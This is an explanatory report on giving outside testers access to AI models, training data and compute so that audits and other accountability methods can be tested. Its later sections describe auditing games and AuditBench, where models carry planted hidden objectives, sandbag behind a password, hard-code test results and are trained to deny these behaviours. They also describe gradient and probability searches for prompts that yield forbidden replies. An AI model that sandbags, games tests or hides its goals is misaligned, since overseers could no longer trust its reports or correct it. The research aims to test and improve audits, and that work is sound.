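# Access to AI models, training data and computing power for testing accountability mechanisms

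## What accountability mechanisms are and why outsiders need access to test them

An AI accountability mechanism is a procedure that produces evidence about an AI system or its developer and links that evidence to consequences. Familiar examples are audits, required disclosures and certificates. Regulators, customers and courts rely on these mechanisms to judge systems they cannot inspect themselves, but an auditor can miss a fault, a company can omit unfavorable information from a disclosure, and a certificate can attest to very little. People outside the developer can test for these failures only if they have access to AI models, the data those models were trained on, and compute, meaning the processors and processor time needed to run, examine or train a model.

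The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, did much to define the terms. Its 2023 *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* invited views on measures that give "reliable evidence to external stakeholders" that AI systems are legal, effective, ethical and safe. The resulting *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) extended this definition by treating accountability as "a chain of inputs linked to consequences". On this view, a developer that publishes details of its training data is accountable only if someone, such as a regulator, litigant or buyer, can act on them.

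The main accountability mechanisms differ in how they gather evidence. An audit is a structured examination of a system or developer against a stated claim or standard. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) lists four arrangements for auditing: by an independent body with government-backed powers to punish, by agencies within government, by private experts, or by the company itself, which then publishes some of the results. In red-teaming, testers adopt an attacker's mindset and look for any way to make the system misbehave, without a fixed standard. In disclosure, the developer publishes information, often in a set format such as the model card, which briefly describes a model's intended uses, measured performance and limits. A certificate formally attests that a system, or an auditor, meets some standard. Incident reporting collects cases from actual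 use. Goodman recommends that incident databases include near misses as well as harms, since a system can be unsafe before it causes an accident.

For example, New York City requires employers that use software to rank job applicants to tell the applicants, have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year, and publish a summary of the audit. Suppose the software puts forward 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the auditor reports their ratio, 0.70. Federal employment guidelines have long treated a ratio under 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact, so a rejected applicant or a regulator could cite this result as evidence.

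### Auditing a system and testing an audit method

An auditor who computes that ratio is examining one tool, and no number of such audits will show whether the ratio is a good way to catch discriminatory tools. A tool that applies the same criteria to everyone could score 0.70 because the men who applied that month happened to have more experience. The ratio could also be 0.95 for a tool that marks down older women, if it favours younger ones. To learn how often the method makes each kind of error, a researcher has to test it on some tools already known to discriminate and others known not to.

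A lie detector's reading on a suspect, for example, doesn't show whether the machine works. To find out, a tester collects 200 recorded statements, 100 lies and 100 truths, labels each one from independent knowledge of the facts, and runs the machine on all of them. If it flags 80 of the lies and 10 of the truths, its miss rate is 20% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. The tester needs both rates, because a machine that flagged every statement would miss no lies. The rates also help determine how likely a flagged statement is to be a lie. Among 1,000 statements of which only 20 are lies, the same machine would flag 16 lies and 98 truths, so about one in seven flagged statements would be a lie.

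The labels on those recordings are the ground truth, the known correct answers against which a tester scores a method. Ground truth is hard to obtain for AI systems. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) explains that when a model does not show a dangerous behaviour in a test of what it can do, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the test failed to elicit it. Tests of behaviour therefore set only a lower bound on the harm a model might do, and a clean result from a method with an unknown miss rate is difficult to interpret.

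Researchers can get around this by creating the ground truth themselves. Reuel and colleagues point to "model organisms", smaller and simpler models that researchers build with a particular property to check whether an evaluation detects it. The same method could be used to test the hiring audit. A researcher could train twenty copies of a screening model, ten of them on records altered so that women score lower, then give all twenty to an auditor without saying which are which and count the auditor's mistakes. The researcher would need a model that can be retrained, applicant data and enough compute for twenty training runs, but not access to the product the employer bought.

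Results from cases that researchers build may not carry over to real ones. Volunteers told to lie in a laboratory may give themselves away in ways that practised liars do not, so a detector that works well on the volunteers may do badly on real liars. Similarly, a bias that a researcher planted may be cruder than one that came from historical records. Reuel and colleagues add that small models built for testing would probably not help with properties that only the most capable models have. They list testing evaluation methods across different models and contexts among the field's open problems.

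### The argument for access

The case for giving outsiders models, data and compute appears in many places and seldom in full. Laid out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers' assessments of their own systems are partial.
2. Outsiders who want to check those systems, or to develop ways of checking them, need models, data and compute.
3. A few firms hold most of these resources.
4. So outsiders can develop checks that the public has reason to trust only if the firms share what they hold, or someone else supplies it.

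Developers have an interest in the results of their own assessments, and Reuel and colleagues repeat the common complaint that they should not mark their own homework. Developers may also lack the staff or incentive to study their systems as fast as they build them, which would leave even honest assessments incomplete. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI or Google, grant that developers have good reasons for some secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and personal data and preventing misuse of their systems. But developers can also use these reasons to avoid scrutiny.

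How much access and computing power outsiders need depends heavily on what they want to know. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) explains that a researcher looking for discriminatory outcomes may need only a system's inputs and outputs, while judging the damage that a malicious user could do with an advanced model may take much deeper access. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a checker will not always need a developer's resources. But the checker may have to run the model a great many times, and some models are too large for a single computer. It is safe to say that some checks need a good deal of access or computing power, and the argument for giving outsiders these resources rests only on that claim.

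There is broad support for the claim that compute is concentrated. Goodman places it in the largest companies and some elite universities, and Reuel and colleagues write that industry now uses far more than other researchers have. It is less clear that this is what holds researchers back. Reuel and colleagues cite a survey by Musser and colleagues (2023) in which most academic researchers did not name compute as their main constraint, but also several studies that found the gap shuts academics out of work on the most advanced systems. Both findings can be true, since most academics do not work on those systems. The AI company Anthropic told NTIA that red-teaming talent is also concentrated in private laboratories. Grants of computing time do not address that shortage of skilled people elsewhere.

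The argument is weakest in its step to the conclusion. Suppose a developer hires one outside auditor, gives that auditor confidential access to everything, and shares nothing with anyone else. Brundage and colleagues themselves suggest this kind of privileged access as a way to check claims without exposing secrets. It could be enough to audit a particular system, and for that purpose the premises give no reason to share more widely. But it does much less to test the audit method, because nobody else can try the auditor's procedure on known cases, and a client has little reason to pay to find out that the procedure misses, say, a third of them. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) also reports that people who responded to its consultation feared auditors may end up captured by the companies that hire them.

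The argument for wide sharing is therefore strongest for testing methods, which is also when researchers can often use models other than a company's latest product. The argument for access to the latest product is narrower, because it supports admitting at least one competent, independent examiner but doesn't establish how many.

Access alone does not guarantee accountability. Brundage and colleagues warn that nobody may check a claim even when it can be checked, and that when a check shows a claim to be false, the people harmed may lack the power to get anything corrected.

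### Where the proposal came from

That 2020 report, which had fifty-nine authors and grew out of an April 2019 workshop, did much to link compute with accountability. AI companies had by then published many statements of ethical principle, and critics had begun to speak of "ethics washing". Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make claims that others could test. Nine of their ten recommendations concern measures such as audits, red-teaming, incident sharing and secure hardware. The tenth asks governments to pay for substantially more computing power for academics, specifically so that they can verify industry's claims about its systems.

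The paper describes four ways academics could use computing power. They could build open alternatives to commercial systems. They could run copies of commercial models on their own machines and find faults that testing over a remote connection would miss. They could use AI to search for failures in other AI systems, which may take a lot of processing. They could also repeat training runs to check whether a developer had accurately reported the compute involved. The paper favors public money over company donations because how much a company gives is likely to depend on how well it is doing.

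NTIA, a federal agency, took up the theme in a consultation that drew more than 1,400 comments. About 175 came from organisations, nearly half of them companies or trade associations. Goodman divides the flow of information into "push", as when developers publish a model card, and "pull", as when outsiders examine the system themselves. NTIA's *Information Flow* (2024), a chapter of the report, gives the example of an employer who buys a hiring tool and needs to know whether the people in its training data resemble the employer's own applicants. The vendor could push a description of the data, or the employer's auditor could pull the answer by examining the data directly.

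The difference between pushed and pulled information matters because those who push information out choose what to disclose. Goodman compared published model documentation and found it so uneven that a reader could not tell whether a thin passage on training data reflected the nature of the system or a decision by executives. Pulling information avoids that problem, but only people with access can do it. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) records that the organisations and individuals who wrote to the agency named the lack of such access among the chief barriers to accountability.

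In a short section on datasets and compute, the report explains that an evaluator may need to study a system's training data or assemble new test data to decide whether the system discriminates unlawfully in a given setting. Many would-be evaluators have neither, and they also need computing power to process the data. One of the report's eight recommendations is that the government invest in datasets for testing, computing infrastructure for rigorous evaluations, access to systems, with privacy and security safeguards, prizes and bounties for finding flaws, and a legally established and funded National AI Research Resource (a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers). Another is that agencies require independent evaluation of high-risk systems where needed. NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, told reporters that what counts as high risk would differ by sector, according to Axios (2024).

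*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, which appeared four months later, catalogues unsolved technical problems and does not say which policies are desirable. It sorts the problems by six capacities, one of which is access, and by four targets: data, compute, models and deployed systems. The questions about access include how an auditor could study a dataset without exposing the people in it, which audits become possible at each depth of access to a model, and how to divide public compute fairly among users. Reuel and colleagues also note that broad access to some systems may conflict with keeping them secure. They treat much of access as an engineering problem, whereas earlier writers had mostly treated it as something for a company or government to grant. Even a willing government and company might not know how to provide it safely.

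### Builders or auditors

On the day NTIA's report came out, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticized it, arguing that the United States should encourage businesses to hire more AI developers and engineers, and "not divert those resources to hiring more auditors and lawyers". In the statement, published in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Omaar also recommended voluntary frameworks, arguing that they adapt better to a fast-changing technology.

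The concern about cost is fair, and supporters of access have raised it themselves. Brundage and colleagues say in a footnote that academic compute may require significant funding, and that governments should weigh its benefits against other uses of the money. Goodman responds to worries about the cost of mandatory audits by listing ways to save money that commenters had proposed, such as common standards, so that each auditor need not invent one, and tools that let an auditor run specific queries on a dataset without obtaining all of it. There is no record yet of how much these proposals save. Omaar's statement gives no figure for the diversion.

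Goodman also disputes the assumption that scrutiny and adoption conflict. If buyers can compare systems on safety, companies have a reason to compete on it, and a hospital or bank that cannot tell a good system from a bad one may well buy neither. Voluntary frameworks face the same difficulty, since a promise that no outsider can check does little to reassure a cautious customer.

Omaar's objection is weaker against shared models, data and compute than against compulsory audits, because much of what helps evaluators also helps developers. Several commenters told NTIA they wanted more public datasets to help developers and competition. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, argues in a policy submission that open models let researchers adapt systems to new uses as well as look for risks in them. One version of the objection even favours access. If nobody knows how often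 a given kind of audit misses what it looks for, requiring companies to buy that audit may waste their money, and the remedy is to test the method before requiring it.

NTIA's recommendations were not binding. Some built on existing work, including the National Science Foundation's pilot of the National AI Research Resource and the AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024. The report also often relied on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which instructed federal agencies on testing and evaluation. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, ten months after the report appeared, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

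## What each level of access to a model lets a tester find

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. A tester may see only the text that goes in and comes out, or may also watch the calculation in between, change the weights, or read the developer's records of how it made the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts these kinds of access into black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box.

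The current debate over how much access auditors need starts from a paper by Casper and colleagues. Until then, outside audits of leading commercial models had relied mainly on black-box access, and parts of the industry wanted to keep it that way. In 2021 Google, lobbying the European Union over its AI law, wrote that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input and output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They argue that black-box audits miss faults that deeper access exposes, and that a rigorous audit needs white-box and outside-the-box access. Later experiments support their argument most clearly for retraining a model and least clearly for reading its internals.

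### Black-box access

With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and records outputs. A tester of hiring software could submit the same thousand CVs twice, once under men's names and once under women's, and compare the scores. Testers of language models run sets of questions with known answers, try by hand to provoke bad behaviour, or use programs that write and refine prompts automatically. They can also develop an attack on an open-weight model, whose internals they can inspect, and then try it on a closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

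Sending prompts to a model can prove that it fails, and a test that finds no failures still gives evidence about ordinary use. If a tester sends 3,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use and sees no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about 1 in 1,000. But attackers do not choose prompts at random, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. A backdoor, meaning a trigger phrase that switches on harmful behaviour, could easily be among the untested ones.

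A tester who sees only outputs also can't tell which part of a product produced them. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter, and the two can fail in different ways. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached their answers. A developer who knows what the tester will ask can train the model to do well on those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

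### Grey-box access

Here the tester also sees some internal values, most often the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next word. This reduces the number of queries needed to measure the model's behavior. If a model puts a probability of 30% on the right answer to a multiple-choice question, a tester who sees the probabilities can read that figure from a single query, while one who can only sample answers might ask 100 times and still be off by about five percentage points. Seeing the probabilities helps even more with rare events. A reply that the model would begin once in 100,000 attempts may never show up in a sample, but the tester can still read its probability.

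Testers can also use probabilities to search for a prompt that produces a forbidden reply. They change one word, check whether the reply has become slightly more likely, keep the change if it has, and repeat. With black-box access, most of these changes would appear to have no effect, because the model would keep refusing until the search was nearly over.

Grey-box access does not show why the model produced these values. A tester can see exactly how much a CV's score fell when the name changed, without learning what the model associates with the name.

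### White-box access

White-box access lets the tester read the weights, read the activations (the intermediate numbers that the model computes for a particular input), and retrain the model.

Testers can use the weights to search much faster for inputs that cause failures. The gradient of a score, such as the probability of a harmful answer, shows how a small change to each number in the input would affect that score. For an image of 1,000 pixels, a tester with the weights can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass through the calculation, while a tester without them could estimate it by changing one pixel at a time, which takes about 1,000 queries. Text is harder because a word cannot change by a tiny amount, so attack programs use the gradient to shortlist promising word swaps and then try them. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and a human tester would be unlikely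 to think of them. A tester with the weights can also alter the model's activations directly instead of changing the input, which Casper and colleagues call a latent space attack.

Reading activations might in principle provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to the user's politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can do no more than collect conversations and look for pandering. Access to activations also lets the auditor train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do better than chance, the model is probably not carrying that information and so cannot act on it. But an auditor tries only a few classifiers, and their failure doesn't show that every other one would fail. A successful probe doesn't establish that the model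 panders either, because a model may register a user's politics without letting them affect its answers.

The third technique is fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Developers train models not to use certain abilities, but this training may only suppress an ability, and a few new examples can then bring it back. A tester who fine-tunes the model finds out what someone could get it to do after stealing it, or after downloading it if it is an open-weight model.

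None of this tells the tester how the fault got there or whether the developer knew about it.

### Outside-the-box access

The answers to those questions are in the training data, code, documentation, logs and internal test results. These records also include the developer's settings for retraining the model, which can take weeks or months to find for a large model. If the people who rated the model's answers during training all had the same background, an auditor knows which biases to look for first. A list of the developer's own tests shows what the developer has not tested.

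Missing information can also lead a tester to a wrong explanation. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) describes a researcher who published an explanation of a model's odd behaviour that assumed the developer had trained it with human feedback. After publication, several credible sources told the researcher that the developer had not done so, and the explanation no longer held. The observations themselves were sound and had required only black-box access.

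An auditor who has only the developer's records cannot check them against the model's behaviour.

### What retraining uncovers

The clearest support for deeper access comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight "unlearning" methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. Unlearning is extra training meant to erase chosen knowledge, in this case biology that someone could misuse. They saved each method's model at eight points during training and added one that other researchers had released, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks. Five searched for prompts, and six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, removing some of its weights or retraining it.

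The original model answered 70% of a multiple-choice biology test correctly. After the most successful unlearning method, it scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so a black-box tester would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Retraining never took more than 16 steps or 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step recovered more than 25 percentage points. Only one method resisted most of the retraining, and the models it produced could barely write fluent text.

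Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering tests can inform judgments about models that outsiders can reach only through prompts. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two retraining attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that most of the authors had not seen, and retraining matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Retraining therefore gives a cautious estimate of how much an undiscovered prompt might recover.

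Retraining a model gives a cautious estimate of risk, but that estimate can be far too high. The gap between 28% and 66% shows that retraining greatly overstated what any of the five prompt attacks could achieve. For a model whose weights never leave the company, the lower figure may be nearer the real risk. Some of the retraining also used biology papers, so part of the recovery could come from new learning, although a model can learn little in a single step. All 65 models descend from one model of modest size, and larger ones may behave differently.

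### Searching for a fault that someone has planted

Unlike Che and colleagues, an auditor usually does not know what to look for. Several groups have tested this harder task with auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in a model and other teams try to find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The model under audit had learned to pursue a planted objective, exploiting known biases in reward models, which score answers during training in place of human raters. These biases lead reward models to give high marks to some features of an answer for no good reason. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that the planting team also trained the model not to reveal the objective. The auditing teams used behavioural tests, tools for interpreting the model's internals, and analysis of the training data.

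Three of the four teams found the objective. Their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the one team without any data failed. This is some evidence for outside-the-box access, but not much. If the data made no difference and one team failed by chance, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without data. The teams may also have differed in skill. The game used one faulty model and no sound ones, so it could not measure how often auditors would report a hidden objective that did not exist.

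*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added harmless models as decoys. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. The planting team, working with the UK institute, prepared two sandbaggers and three decoys, and gave some models distracting habits such as piling up double negatives. Each sandbagger had a password that restored its full performance, so the organisers had ground truth about its real ability.

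The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes on the activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly: they missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three decoys as sandbaggers. They then had another 80 hours, in which they could also retrain the models, and classified two correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

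Reading transcripts did not work because the planting team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers. Probes correctly pointed to one sandbagger across many tasks, but the double negatives set off false alarms. Retraining on a single correct answer was the most useful method and restored both sandbaggers to full strength. It sometimes improved the decoys too, so a jump in performance did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend retraining to remove sandbagging but are more doubtful about using it for detection. They had one team of auditors and ten models, counting a practice round, and they decline to estimate error rates from so few. Models locked with a password may also be easier to unlock than models that underperform for some other reason.

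Human auditors are scarce and cannot play the same auditing game twice, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent instead. It tested the agent on 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours included flattering the user and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned from examples of the behaviour and others from invented documents describing it, an idea from the Marks game. All the models had further training not to admit to the behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

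With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most effective tools were black-box ones that used a helper model to write many varied prompts, and with the best of these the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs. Tools that read or altered activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but on models trained more strongly against admitting their behaviour, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. In one case, a tool for reading activations raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 by drawing its attention to regulation, but with either of two black-box tools the agent found the same behaviour in 15 runs.

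This result seems to conflict with Casper and colleagues, and it suggests that access to internals does not always help, but the experiment has several limits. The agent often had good evidence and failed to use it. When one model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the internals pointed towards programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A better investigator might do more with the same access. The agent also could not retrain the model or use its training data, the approaches that had done best in the earlier games. The benchmark has no clean models, so it measures misses but not false alarms. Finally, the most successful tools needed more than a chat window, because they wrote the start of the model's reply or dropped the chat format, which a company may not allow.

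### When outputs are enough

Many questions, such as whether hiring software gives women lower scores, are about outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives direct evidence about the particular system, works regardless of the system's internals, and carries less risk than deeper access. An auditor can also ask an AI system the same question as often as necessary.

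This conflicts less with Casper and colleagues than the title of their paper suggests, since a minimum level of access can be necessary without being sufficient. Most of the difference between the two positions depends on the kind of claim being audited. Outputs can prove that a system misbehaves, but they are weak evidence that it lacks an ability, and they were badly misleading in the unlearning experiment.

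To find out what access researchers use, Bucknall and Trager classified 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. Five of the 15 papers on evaluating models relied entirely on a company's application programming interface (API), which lets a program send queries automatically. None of the 25 papers on interpreting models' internals did, nor did any of the 19 on alignment, meaning work to make models behave as users intend. Nearly three-quarters of the alignment papers involved retraining. The interviewees agreed that researchers could still do plenty of useful evaluation with queries alone, although the queries could cost more than a university group could afford.

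Researchers can publish only on what they can access, which may skew these counts. Of the 18 papers by academics, one used a model that the authors or their institution had built. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access had determined which projects they took on. Evaluation papers may therefore use queries partly because companies sell query access.

Black-box results reflect how a system behaves in practice only if the tester and the public are using the same system, and a tester who sees only outputs may be unable to tell whether they are. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* therefore goes too far when it also says that black-box results are sure to reflect the system's behavior in practice.

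### Information and time

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that providers sometimes substitute a weaker version of a model when their servers are overloaded, without telling anyone, or update the model partway through a test. They also report that most outside testers get the same access as any customer. A few get early access to an API, seldom more than a few weeks before release and often with tight limits on the number of queries. A handful of trials, mainly with government institutes, have also included the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. Outsiders hardly ever see training data or the model's internals.

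In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that a tester needs information about a model and time to work, as well as access to it. They combine these three things into levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to the model, to earlier versions and to one without safety training; chain of thought; safety filters on or off | Topics in the training data; standing instructions given to the model; safeguards and how well filters perform; the company's statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
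| AL2 | Retraining on the tester's data; word probabilities; control over how the model picks words; filter responses | Settings used in the released product; detailed methods of the company's tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients; retraining towards any goal the tester sets; full access to filters | Detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports; filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

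The paper proposes these levels as an interpretation of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It suggests AL1 for minor updates and AL3 for models with a large jump in ability, and says companies could provide AL2 now. It reports no known case, as of January 2026, of an outside evaluator trying white-box access on a closed model. The levels are based on published work, expert discussions and the wording of the code. Nobody has measured how many more faults a tester finds at AL2 than at AL1.

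The names of the levels aren't settled either. Charnock and colleagues classify retraining on the tester's own data as grey-box access, Brundage and colleagues classify it as outside-the-box access, and Casper and colleagues include it only with white-box access or something close to it. Access to a model's chain of thought is black-box in one scheme and grey-box in another. Readers therefore learn very little from an audit report that describes the access only as "grey-box", which supports the other main recommendation of Casper and colleagues, that auditors should state exactly what access they had.

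Companies most plainly fail to meet the requirement for testing time. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a quarter of the time that even AL1 requires. Charnock and colleagues expect a tester with three weeks or less to find mainly obvious faults, using existing tests, because there is no time to design new ones or repeat those that go wrong. More information does not help a tester who has no time to read it, though word probabilities can save some time by reducing the number of samples needed. Some faults, such as backdoors, remain very hard to find without white-box access, however much documentation the tester has.

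Longer tests tie up the developer's staff and can delay a release. The model may also change so much over 20 business days that the tester ends up with a version the public never uses. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that an audit lasting a few weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that a deeper one lasting many months costs $1 million or more.

It is hard to say how much extra time would help, because no experiment has varied time alone. The second phase of the sandbagging game gave the auditors both more hours and permission to retrain the models. The first phase is still a useful comparison, since its 160 person-hours equal a week's work for four people. The auditors had prepared most of their methods in advance and still got four of the five models wrong, although they had to examine all five in that time and their opponents had built the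 models to deceive.

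## Open models as a place to test audit methods

Meta published the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. This allowed Che and colleagues to retrain dozens of versions of a model, and Sheshadri and colleagues to plant hidden behaviours in 56 more. Although few people now need an audit of Llama 3 itself, outsiders can use it to measure an audit method's error rates without a company's permission.

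A tester who downloads a model gets black-box, grey-box and white-box access together, and can run as many queries as their computers can handle. The downloaded copy also stays the same, so other laboratories can repeat a test years later if the first one recorded its software and settings. They can confirm that they hold identical weights by comparing checksums (short codes computed from a file). For testing audit methods, the greatest advantage is that the tester can plant a flaw in one copy of the model and leave another unaltered. Because the tester knows which copy has the flaw, they can count how often a method misses it and how often it wrongly reports it in the unaltered copy.

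### Open-weight and fully open models

Published weights usually come without the developer's records, so they do not give outside-the-box access. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers also publish the training data and code. Pythia and Olmo qualify, while Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi are only open-weight. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because Nvidia has released much, but not all, of their data. None of the sixteen notable releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

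The missing training data matters when an audit reports something that nobody planted. If a researcher plants only a habit of flattery and a tool reports that the model favours one country's interests, the result could be a false alarm or a real bias from the model's original training. Sheshadri and colleagues had this difficulty with Llama. They did not remove its existing quirks, so an investigator could find a genuine problem without scoring a point. A researcher with the training data can at least look for the source.

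The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, makes the best-known fully open models. In *Olmo 3*, its November 2025 announcement of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, Ai2 promises to publish the whole "model flow", from datasets to the checkpoints, or copies of the model, saved at each stage of training. The Swiss equivalent is Apertus, which two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, develop with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. Version 1.5, with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, came out on July 24, 2026, according to CSCS (2026). Public AI promised in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* that intermediate checkpoints would follow within weeks.

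Checkpoints let a researcher plant a flaw during ordinary training instead of in a short round of extra training at the end. The researcher could take a checkpoint from halfway through training and continue training two copies, one on the original data and one on data with biased documents mixed in. This would produce a clean model and a flawed one with the same early history. A researcher could also run an audit tool on successive checkpoints to see whether it detects the flawed behaviour when it first appears or only much later.

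Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, made this kind of work common. Researchers used its checkpoints to study how models memorise text and acquire abilities. But Pythia's largest model scores about as well as guessing on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, which makes it poorly suited to testing whether an audit can detect hidden knowledge. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes a successor, released on November 30, 2026, with five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Even the smallest model scores well above chance on multiple-choice questions, and Ai2 trained it in about a day on a single machine with eight processors.

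### Planting a behaviour and scoring the tools

AuditBench, the set of 56 altered models, is an example of a test with planted flaws. One of its fourteen planted behaviours is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

The builders trained Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, to play PRISM-4, a product of a fictitious company called Nexus Research. To plant the behaviour, they trained some models on 3,000 conversations that displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones so that the models would otherwise act normally. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had behaved this way.

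They then checked that each altered model had the intended behaviour by running it through 50 scenarios designed to bring the behaviour out and having another language model score the replies. Every altered model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. Without this check, an auditor could have found nothing because the model didn't have the behaviour.

Many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The builders therefore ran a program that tried to extract confessions, used a language model to rewrite the confessing replies to remove the admission, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. For half of the models they used a stronger method, which also marked the original confessions as replies to avoid. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with the two ways of training against confession, which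 produced four models per behaviour.

The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the model it was auditing and, in most configurations, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it made its ten guesses. A language model then compared the guesses with the planted behaviour. Each configuration had 896 attempts in total.

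Chat alone rarely exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic, and none of the tools for reading or altering activations helped. The agent succeeded with a tool that made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the model treated people from different companies. For models with the weaker training against confession, the agent then identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs when the model had been trained on documents and in 14 of 16 when it had been trained on conversations.

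Success depended heavily on how the builders had planted the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confession, but in 22.2% on models that had learned it from conversations and had stronger training. The best tool overall has the model continue raw text instead of chatting, which suits a model trained on documents, and it succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easier group. On the harder group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. If the builders had planted behaviours only through documents, they could have reported the best tool's high success rate without discovering how little the tools helped on the harder group.

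Some tools made the agent worse. One altered the model's activations to push it towards honesty. The agent's success rate fell from 35.5% with chat alone to 22.3%, because the altered models often produced false confessions of faults, which the agent then pursued. Another tool gave the agent summaries of earlier automated tests. With these, it found a model that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Testing either tool without an investigator using it could have missed these losses.

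These percentages are an unreliable guide to the error rates of real audits, for several reasons. With ten guesses, an agent could name a common fault such as flattery without having learned much about the model. The 896 attempts cover only fourteen behaviours, so they are weaker evidence about other behaviours than their number suggests. The builders also used twelve of the models to develop their tools, then included those twelve in the published results. One of them was the model opposed to AI regulation, on which a tool for reading activations had helped the agent.

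Other researchers can address some of these problems, because Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, the training data and the agent. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses the set to test two further methods, both of which compare an altered model with a reference model. One isolates the strongest direction of change in the weights. The other amplifies differences in word probabilities, so that words the planted behaviour has made slightly more likely become easier to detect. The paper finds that the changes in the weights are highly concentrated, but this may be partly because the AuditBench team planted the behaviours by training small add-ons that can change each table of weights in only 64 directions. An outside auditor of a closed product would also seldom have the earlier version needed for the comparison.

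### Examining large open models remotely

A published model may still be too large for a university group to run. One version of Llama 3.1, for instance, has 405 billion parameters. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) surveyed the machine-learning literature and found a growing gap in the study of large models' internals. To narrow this gap, they built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that runs large open models for researchers.

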